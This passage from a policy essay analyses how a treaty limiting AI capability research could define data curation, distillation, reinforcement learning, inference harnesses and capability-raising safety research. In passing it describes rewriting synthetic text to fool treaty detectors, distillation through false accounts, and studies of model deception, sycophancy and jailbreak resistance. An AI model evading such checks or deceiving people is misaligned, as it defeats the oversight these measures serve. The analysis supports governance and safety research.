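The choice of test affected the results. The Pile, which includes medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that little of this material helps with general questions in English. They expect that tests of coding or problem solving would give very different figures.

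They also used small models, which have little spare capacity for bad text. A large model might do better with more text, even if much of it is poor, so the 12-fold gain may shrink near a treaty's compute cap. But Gundlach and colleagues cite a study at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP whose researchers claimed a tenfold gain for their own filtered dataset. Most of the older web collections in that study were within a factor of three of each other.

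### How much of the progress is data

The case that better data accounts for a large share of algorithmic progress starts from how little the models seem to have changed. Epoch AI's Anson Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At his guess of tenfold progress a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is hard to explain by changes to the architecture. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that forecasters label all progress not explained by compute as "algorithmic", even though most of it comes from better data. He cites how heavily modern datasets are processed and how much developers spend on them. Surge AI, which sells training data, has reported revenue above $1 billion.

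Gundlach and colleagues put the contribution of data much lower, at no more than a factor of 3. But they took this figure from other people's research, called it highly uncertain and left it out of their main total. They ran no experiments with different datasets.

The two estimates conflict less than they appear to. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the gains that Patel and Han found, while a factor of 3 is about a quarter of Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale total of 75.8. But that total includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whereas Patel and Han started with GPT-2, already a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also based their estimate for data on collections from before 2024, and they now say that newer ones such as UltraFineWeb could matter more.

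For a treaty signed today, the period since GPT-2 is the better guide, because the switch from LSTMs to transformers cannot be repeated. That favours the larger estimate, though two-thirds is probably too high for big models. Patel and Han think model research was valuable mainly because it let developers use more compute, by preventing crashes and memory shortages, but their measure does not capture this benefit. Ho notes that some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

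### When assembling a dataset becomes research

Hospitals, publishers and libraries routinely collect text. A rule on "data curation", one of the headings in the November agreement by Scher and colleagues, could cover all of them.

Suppose a hospital assembles 20 billion tokens of case notes and medical papers. These would make up less than 1 per cent of a 2.4-trillion-token dataset, and the Pile's results suggest they would do little for general ability. Training a 1-billion-parameter model once on the corpus would take 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, far below the reporting threshold, so the hospital would not have to show inspectors its patients' records. Above the threshold, the agreement gives inspectors supervised access to the training data, with protections against copying.

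Cleaning a web crawl is much closer to capability research, since Patel and Han found most of their gains there. But search companies and archives also remove duplicates and spam, and AI developers filter out child sexual abuse material. A ban on all cleaning would also stop this work.

Graded mathematics problems are harder to classify. A school publisher might own 10,000 problems with answers, sorted by difficulty. A short program that compares a model's answers with the publisher's turns the collection into a reinforcement learning environment. Restricting the problems would affect schools, while restricting the program would mean regulating code that a student could write in an afternoon.

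A chatbot company can accumulate a dataset without planning to, because running its service, which the November agreement allows, produces logs of questions, answers and signs of whether users were satisfied. Since a model wrote the answers, training another model on them is also distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of other people's conversations with American models.

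Data work could sensibly count as research when somebody trains models on different versions of a dataset to learn which version makes them more capable. This definition would leave the hospital, the publisher and the chatbot company free to collect their data, but it would restrict much of the work behind modern web filters. It would also cover work that AI could speed up considerably. Greenblatt noted that many past data improvements look like something automated researchers could find by running such tests.

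But these comparisons would be hard to detect. Patel and Han's main grid had 49 combinations of recipe and dataset, at about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP each. Sixteen H100s could run all 49 in under three hours at the speed the November drafters assume. An experienced curator might also choose good data without running any tests.

### Spreading capabilities and raising the frontier

Distillation mainly helps developers catch up with leading models and does not by itself advance the frontier. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* says distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities but can preserve selected skills in a smaller system that costs less to run.

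The boundary is less clear when a developer adds information the teacher model did not have, for example by checking mathematical answers with a program or, possibly, by combining the best answers of several teachers. A treaty could permit copying a teacher's answers but restrict using an outside check to select among them. That restriction could also cover ordinary quality control, which involves throwing out wrong answers.

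A compute cap also has to specify whose compute counts. DistilBERT's training took about 3 per cent of its teacher's compute, a gain of about 33 times if the teacher's compute is excluded. If the developer has to train the teacher too, the total is 103 per cent of the teacher's compute and the saving disappears. Even with an existing teacher, generating the data can take more compute than training the student. A model uses roughly 2 FLOP per parameter to write a token, so a teacher with 100 billion parameters needs 2 × 10^22 FLOP to write 100 billion tokens. Training a 1-billion-parameter student on them takes only 6 × 10^20. Under the November agreement, the developer would not have to report the student's training run, although generating the data and training the student together took about twice the reporting threshold.

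Another gap in the agreement is that its 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training would not apply to a developer who trained a new student model from scratch on a public model's answers. That run could use up to 10^24 FLOP if inspectors approved it and its techniques.

### Legal definitions of distillation

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The provision, which the legislature later removed, defined "knowledge distillation" as supervised learning in which a larger model or its output helps train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

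Each part of that definition would have left a loophole. A student as large as its teacher is not "smaller", and one that learns only the teacher's mathematical skills may not have similar capabilities overall. If the teacher scores the student's attempts instead of supplying answers, the method is reinforcement learning, which is not supervised. The cost threshold would have exempted still more. Even the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for a whole training run is barely above it. American security agencies object that this figure leaves out the true cost of the distilled data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

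In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies call distillation itself legitimate and useful, but object to collecting restricted capabilities on an industrial scale, often through intermediaries that hide who is querying the models. Their objection is part of a wider dispute between the United States and China. China has rejected the accusations, and its officials defend distillation as a standard technique.

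The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a bill that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities using improper "query-and-copy" techniques on American models. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's (2026) *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* urged the government to pass it. Hansen describes distillation as something companies do with false accounts, which makes wrongdoing part of the definition and would exclude a company that distils its own model.

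Rules against theft can reasonably depend on permission and nationality, but a limit on research cannot. An American company that contracts for a million answers from a model gets the same training data as a Chinese company that obtains them through false accounts, and the student models trained on those answers could end up equally capable. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Chinese model, among others, to produce early training data for its own model. A rule against theft from American models would not cover this.

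### Three possible limits on training data

Scher acknowledges that data improvements may be hard to define in an agreement. He suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated data, the models that may generate it, or the domains it covers.

A limit on the amount of synthetic text would miss most of the gain that Patel and Han measured, because it came largely from selecting better web pages. It would also restrict harmless uses, such as a hospital translating its case notes with AI. Scher suggests that inspectors could use software to detect AI-written text, but such software makes mistakes. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, and the detector flags 70 per cent of AI-written text and 2 per cent of human text. It would flag 5.4 per cent of a dataset exactly at the limit. If a developer rewrote its synthetic text so that the detector caught only 20 per cent of it, a dataset with four times the permitted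 share would produce almost the same reading, 5.6 per cent.

Limiting which models may generate data fits distillation better. An agreement could approve some older, weaker models as teachers, and the hospital could use one of them for its translations. The main difficulty is proving where a text came from. A developer could buy conversation logs, have people retype answers, or claim that an approved model wrote them. Scher cites proposals for verifying which data a developer used to train a model, but says they need more research. Even if they worked, they would only confirm which text went into the model, not where it came from.

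Limiting how much training data can come from a particular domain is most useful against a specific skill, as in Scher's example of capping code at 5 per cent of the data. It does little to limit general ability, which can improve with ordinary English text. A developer could respond to a cap on code by explaining algorithms in prose, and inspectors would have to decide whether a textbook chapter counted as code. Extending the limit to mathematics would also affect medical statistics and engineering.

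The limit on models used to generate data seems the most promising of the three because it restricts the spread of capabilities from strong models without affecting most ordinary datasets. Web filtering would still need a separate rule.

### How the four definitions handle data

An effect-based definition can distinguish a better web crawl from a medical corpus, but only if both sides accept the test. A rule based on general English questions would restrict UltraFineWeb but might permit a dataset that greatly improved coding. For distillation, the rule would also have to specify whether the teacher model's compute counts.

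A list-based definition that named data curation would restrict far too much. The November agreement's whitelist restricts too little, because it approves techniques rather than datasets. Once the technical body approved filtering with a classifier, developers could keep using better datasets made that way unless an inspector objected to the data itself. A list of approved teacher models would be narrower and more useful.

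A scale-based definition permits most of this work, since people can collect, clean and grade data with hardly any model training. It would cover large distillation projects better if it counted the compute used to generate the data.

An actor-based definition would miss the companies that sell data and environments to frontier developers, unless the authority designated them too. It is more useful against distillation, because the owner of a closed model can watch for bulk collection. Help Net Security lists signs of this, such as accounts that run day and night. A licence could require the owner to look for these signs and limit suspicious accounts. But anyone with enough chips can run an openly released model privately and collect as many answers as they like.

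## Reinforcement learning, post-training and inference-time methods

A developer with no stronger model to copy can improve a finished model by letting it learn from its own attempts. The developer can also improve the model without changing its parameters, by giving it more time to reason or connecting it to better software. Researchers disagree about whether these methods create new abilities or only bring out existing ones, and the disagreement matters for any rule that restricts gains in capability.

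### Learning from checkable answers

For some problems, a program can check the answer by comparing it with a known solution or by running the model's code through a set of tests. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts each problem several times, and the program gives a reward of 1 to each correct attempt and 0 to each wrong one. (Learning from human feedback uses people's preferences instead.) GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, then compares the attempts with each other:

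advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

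### Spending more compute on each answer

A model can use more inference compute to improve its answers by producing a longer chain of reasoning. It can also answer the same question many times, and the developer can then pick an answer by running tests, having a second model rate the candidates, or taking the most common result. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools such as a web browser, keeps a record of its earlier steps, and often divides a task among several copies of it.

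In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 821 difficult mathematics problems. It solved 10.2 per cent of them on a single attempt, but 69.1 per cent when one correct answer in 256 attempts was enough. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, an attempt of 1,000 tokens uses 2 × 7 × 10^9 × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and 256 attempts use 3.6 × 10^15. A developer with a reliable way to spot the correct answer could therefore raise accuracy almost sevenfold with 256 times the inference compute. Each problem would still take less than four seconds on an H100 at peak speed.

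Extra attempts bring diminishing returns. If every problem had the same 10.2 per cent chance of success, eleven attempts would solve 69 per cent of them. It took 256 attempts because many problems were much harder than average. The calculation also depends on a reliable way to check answers. Tests can do this for computer code, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan.

### Five kinds of enhancement

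A better prompt and a web browser are hard to compare because they help with different tasks. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) put such methods on a common scale by estimating their compute-equivalent gains. They sorted them into five types, and the table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Inference cost, as multiple of original |
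|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
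| Data for fine-tuning | Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the methods studied had a gain above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. All five examples would easily exceed the sample threshold of 1.5.

These are rough estimates, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. For Toolformer, they noted that a model with 6.7 billion parameters had beaten GPT-3, which used about 20 times as much training compute. The gains are also often narrow, while extra pre-training tends to help with many tasks. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, and it had a gain of more than 3,900 on that skill but none on many other language tests.

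Reasoning models have since made the categories less distinct. In 2023, users mostly got step-by-step reasoning by asking for it in a prompt. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length without being asked, so training now produces a behaviour that once required no change to the parameters. The low costs in the table are also a poor guide to the current cost of this training.

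### One attempt or 256

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it as training continued.

| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning was much more likely than its base model to solve a problem on one attempt, but it solved fewer of the problems when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones. In another comparison, on 30 competition problems, a model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which were among the 23 that its base model solved. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by training on its answers did better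 than its base model at every number of attempts.

Reinforcement learning raises the score on one attempt more consistently than it lowers the score on many. In a test of six reinforcement learning algorithms, three of the resulting models scored slightly above the base model's 69.1 per cent at 256 attempts. A short run seems to leave that score roughly unchanged, but it clearly declined with longer GRPO training.

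Later work gives some support to both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the early improvement came from formatting answers correctly, but sustained training also modestly improved reasoning.

One objection to these comparisons is that a model given 256 attempts may get some answers right by guessing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that reinforcement learning then helped at every number of attempts. The criticism is fair, but guessing cannot explain all of the base model's success. Yue and colleagues checked its reasoning by hand on the 25 hardest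 school problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in coding, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests.

Others argue that researchers stopped training too early or chose tasks the base model already knew. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models that made almost no progress on unfamiliar programming tasks for a long time and then improved abruptly. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images solved none of the harder mazes in up to 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10 per cent of the mazes with two turns. On difficult mathematics, however, *MATH-Beyond* (2025) found that reinforcement learning only modestly expanded the range of problems models could solve, even with 1,024 attempts at problems the base model had failed.

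In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these problems and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But because the teacher supplied some of the missing reasoning, the result does not show that reinforcement learning alone can expand a model's abilities.

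*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. The model may occasionally produce complete solutions, know each step but be unable to combine them, or lack some of the steps. In experiments on artificial tasks with three small models, some models that had mastered every step still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of training on combined steps let reinforcement learning work.

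Qu's account fits the conflicting results better than either side's general claim. On familiar mathematics, reinforcement learning seems mostly to make existing abilities more reliable. There is real evidence that it can do more, but it comes mainly from small models, artificial tasks or training with a teacher's help. Frontier developers run much larger experiments and may have seen different results.

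### Opposite verdicts from the same training

Suppose a treaty restricted any method that raised the share of problems solved by a factor of 1.5 or more. At 450 training steps, GRPO raised the one-attempt score by a factor of 2.8, so the treaty would restrict it. With the same model, training and problems, the 256-attempt score fell to 0.92 times its original value, so under that measure the treaty would permit GRPO, and the method would appear to reduce capability.

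A drafter could try to exempt methods that only bring out existing abilities. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call a method elicitation if it makes behaviours more likely that a model could already reach with a limited amount of sampling, and creation if it adds to what the model can reach. They also show how far elicitation can go. When training includes a penalty, β, for moving away from the base model, the best possible result is

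new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

With β = 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies a correct answer's weight by e^10, or about 22,000. A correct answer that appeared once in 1,000 attempts would then appear 96 per cent of the time. One that appeared once in a billion attempts would appear only about once in 45,000 attempts.

Whether the first of these counts as creating an ability depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. In ten attempts, it would almost never have found the answer, so the training created the ability, but in 10,000 it almost certainly would have, so the training only elicited it. A treaty that used this distinction would need to specify the number of attempts.

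The right number of attempts depends partly on the danger. An attacker trying to break into a computer system can try 256 times, because a successful break-in is easy to recognise. Reliability matters more for an agent working alone on a long task. If an agent gets each step of a 50-step task right 90 per cent of the time, it finishes without a mistake about once in 200 tries. At 99 per cent, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. Elicitation can therefore make long tasks practical by making a model more reliable at steps it could already do, which is a good reason not to exempt it.

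### Inference in the November agreement

The November agreement by Scher and colleagues is inconsistent about inference. Its definition excludes methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, and Article VIII's clause on capability and efficiency covers only training methods. But in their notes on that article, the drafters count better inference algorithms as algorithmic progress, which they say a ban would need to cover.

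Suppose a researcher finds a better way for a model to search among possible chains of reasoning, without any new training. Her lawyer could cite the definition and the training clause to argue that the work isn't covered. An official could argue that it is, citing the notes and Article VIII's opening words about research that would materially advance toward superintelligence. If she then trained the model to search this way unaided, the lawyer's argument would fail, although the improvement might be the same size.

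The drafters were less concerned about inference for practical reasons. They wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They also thought it would be much harder to check how an existing model was being used than whether someone was training a new one. However, the agreement's FLOP limits apply only to training runs, so a developer who could not train a better model would have a strong reason to work on inference.

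### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

A September 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much the software around a model can affect its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, scored by comparing a player's efficiency with that of humans. A program called a harness passes each turn to the model and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

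The Standard harness lets the model keep any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations. The two best scores come from different reasoning settings, so it is fairest to compare scores within the same row of the table.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
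| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, the second harness raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost from $26,098 to $17,332, so higher inference spending does not explain the gain. With the Standard harness, more reasoning usually helped, but with the second it made little difference.

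OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while using a sixth of the output tokens. The company attributed much of the model's earlier confusion to the harness, which had discarded its reasoning after every move. On this view, the new settings let the model use an ability it already had.

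ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the other harness to measure what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness.

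An authority measuring capability gains would have to make the same choice. If it tested every model with the Standard harness, it might miss a developer's improvements to memory. If it let developers use their own software, it might restrict a programmer for a gain that came from changing two settings.

### A product team that improves an agent's memory

Suppose a company sells an agent that processes insurance claims, and its engineers write a better program for summarising long cases. The agreement's definition and training clause would not cover this work, because it involves no training. But the exemption for applied research might not apply, because the same program could help an agent that does AI research. An official who followed the drafters' notes could therefore restrict the work.

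It would be better to permit work on harnesses, the software built around a model. Thousands of companies build them, and inspectors could not realistically review each change. Restricting only the model's developer would not stop the gains either. Strands Agents, a software project, claims that its open-source harness raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 to 99.95 per cent, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. The higher score is self-reported and may cover a different set of games, but it suggests how much people outside the developer might achieve.

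If a treaty halted larger training runs but permitted this work, existing models would keep improving. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, in which protective measures begin before a model reaches the level of capability considered dangerous. A treaty could similarly set its training cap low enough to leave room for later gains from tools and memory. Nobody knows how large those gains could be, so the size of this allowance would have to be a guess.

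The answer should change if the team also trains the model to use its memory better. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning and with long conversations summarised, which may partly explain why these settings helped so much. A project to improve that training would be post-training research, even if the company called it product work.

### How the four definitions handle post-training and inference

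An effect-based definition could restrict most of this work or very little of it. The authority would have to specify the test, the number of attempts, the reasoning effort and the harness before anyone could calculate a gain. Developers would dispute each choice, since any one of them could change whether a method is restricted.

A list-based definition gives the product team the clearest answer, provided the drafters remove the conflict between the wording and the notes. But a list that includes reinforcement learning and excludes prompting would restrict researchers from training a model to get better at step-by-step reasoning, while still letting users ask the model to reason that way.

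A scale-based definition would cover the largest reinforcement learning runs but permit much of the research that uses less compute. The 450-step GRPO run used 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each. Even if every attempt had reached the maximum of 8,192 tokens, generating the attempts and training on them would have taken about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the agreement's reporting threshold. If the student's eight chips were H100s, they could do that in under eight hours at the speed the drafters assume. Prompting and scaffolding would not count towards a limit on training, though they would count towards a monthly budget for all computing.

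An actor-based definition would cover OpenAI's work on Astra's memory but not the insurance company's work on its agent, even if both teams wrote the same program. This kind of definition works better for large reinforcement learning runs, because few organisations can afford them. To cover work on prompts and scaffolding, the authority would have to designate almost everyone who builds software on top of a language model.

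## Safety research that also raises capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the most widely used post-training methods, began as safety research. OpenAI used it to make language models more truthful and less offensive, and it also made them far more useful. A treaty that exempted all safety research would have let this work continue, while one with no exemption might have stopped it.

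### Learning from human preferences

A model trained only to predict text has not learned to do what its user wants. If someone asks it a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI tried to fix this in GPT-3. Labellers first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's own answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. A reward model gives each answer a score, r, usually fitted so that

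chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r of B − r of A))

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73 per cent of the time. In the last step, reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable.

Labellers preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 ± 3 per cent of the time, or 71 ± 4 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. AIwire (2022) quotes OpenAI's Jan Leike as saying that aligning the models increased their usefulness more than training a model 100 times larger would.

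The small model also needs about 135 times less compute to generate each token, so an effect-based rule that relied on this kind of test would have restricted the method. A rule based on the many language tests where Davidson and colleagues noted no gain would have permitted it.

### Whether the research sped up AI

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI until the start of 2021 and defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions and train it towards the ones they approve of. He expected this to fail once people could no longer judge the actions well. He wanted to study remedies such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, but those remedies build on the basic method, which nobody had yet made work.

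Christiano thinks the method did little harm by advancing capability. Safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed up AI, so he expects them to contribute little to its progress. He also argues that other people would have developed the method anyway, and that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. Holding the method back might have led people to underestimate language models for longer, followed by a more abrupt change when they found out. He makes a "wild" guess that his work from 2017 to 2020, including early language model training, made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

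A critic in the comments replied that human feedback was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of investment in capabilities research. Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved too, and that ChatGPT spread quickly because anyone could easily talk to it.

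Christiano and the critic disagreed less in their estimates than in their arguments. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback.

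The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as evidence that imitation was a poor substitute. Sydney behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially unviable, and an outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without human feedback. The comparison would be useful if the guess was right, but nobody in the discussion could confirm it.

Even a few weeks may matter for safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work. Christiano concedes that he could have waited. The more advanced methods he hoped to test needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected.

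Christiano's argument that others would have done the same work is reasonable when anyone can do the research, but it would not hold under a treaty. If a treaty banned everyone except an exempted safety team from developing training with human feedback, that team's work would have a much larger effect on capability than his did.

### Reading a model's insides and checking its steps

Interpretability research studies how a trained model works internally. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, an induction head helps the model write "Lovelace" after the next "Ada".

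Later that year, a team that included inventors of FlashAttention built a small test of this behaviour for state-space models, which process text without attention. Existing state-space models did badly on it, so the team designed a component, H3, that could pass. A 125-million-parameter model that combined H3 with some attention predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size.

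The gain from H3 was small, and its design also drew on a memory test from older research, so it is hard to tell how much the interpretability finding contributed. A treaty could restrict the design of H3 as architecture research without restricting the study of induction heads. That study proposed no new architecture, and an official who read it in advance would have had little reason to stop it.

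Research on supervision raises capability more directly. With step-by-step supervision, people mark each line of a model's reasoning instead of marking only the final answer. This appeals to safety researchers because the model gets no credit for reaching the right answer by bad reasoning. In OpenAI's 2023 paper "Let's Verify Step by Step", a model trained on such marks chose among 1,860 attempts at each mathematics problem. It picked a correct one for 78 per cent of the problems, compared with 72 per cent for a model trained only on final answers.

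AI feedback saves human labour as well. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, also from 2022, a model compares answers against written principles, so people do not have to label harmful answers. A developer who replaced the principles with a marking guide for computer code could use much the same method to train a model to write better code.

Both methods belong to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully judge. Ren, Basart and colleagues complain in *Safetywashing* (2024) that researchers increasingly use the term for step-by-step feedback and better mathematics scores rather than for specific safety problems.

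### Measuring the overlap

*Safetywashing* is the main attempt to measure how closely safety and capability are related. Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test to the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most from model to model:

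capability score = w₁ × (score on test 1) + … + w₁₂ × (score on test 12)

This single number captured about 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the more capable model always scored as safer, and −100 per cent means that it always scored as less safe.

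| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
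| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other, so the first four benchmarks in the table tracked capability about as well as an ordinary capability test does. Ren and colleagues found that this was true of around half of the safety benchmarks they studied.

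A benchmark's subject poorly predicted its correlation with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions with too little information to answer and another with enough. The correlation with capability was −37.3 per cent for the first set and 76.8 per cent for the second. Google DeepMind had nevertheless reported results on the second set as evidence of safety.

Ren and colleagues give three reasons why people present capability work as safety work. Anything from a safety team tends to count as safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants from funders who care about safety. If a research ban exempted safety research, people would have a much stronger reason to do this, since the label could decide whether a project was legal.

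The study is less useful for writing the exemption itself, because it compares different models, while people applying a treaty would have to judge a method applied to one model. For example, the Brier score measures the squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Across language models, it had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy. This shows that more capable models tend to get better scores, but it does not show that every method of improving the score makes a model more capable. Researchers can still use the score to compare ways of improving calibration in a single model.

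In the study, more capable models were more sycophantic, but a method that reduced sycophancy could still improve reasoning. The study left out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks. Most of the chat models it tested were small by today's standards.

### Automated safety researchers

A later experiment comes closer to what a treaty would need by comparing the same model before and after training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a method, wrote the code and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent tried again, for up to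 48 hours. The score for each safety benchmark was

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved.

For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. Human experts proposed ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. The comparison favoured the agents because the experts could not revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts.

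Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's score on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Their results are therefore good evidence that developers can improve safety without losing much capability, at least as those three tests measure it. But a method that raised capability would also have passed. A treaty would need the opposite check, rejecting any method that clearly raised a model's scores on capability tests.

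The same system could probably search for capability methods if someone replaced the safety benchmarks with tests of mathematics and programming. Chen and colleagues did not try this, but they worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, partly because feedback on capability is easier to obtain. A program can check code in seconds, while some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

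Methods that work on small models may not work on frontier models. The safety methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents trained, but these larger models had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Methods for raising capability might transfer less well, especially if their gains depend on scale.

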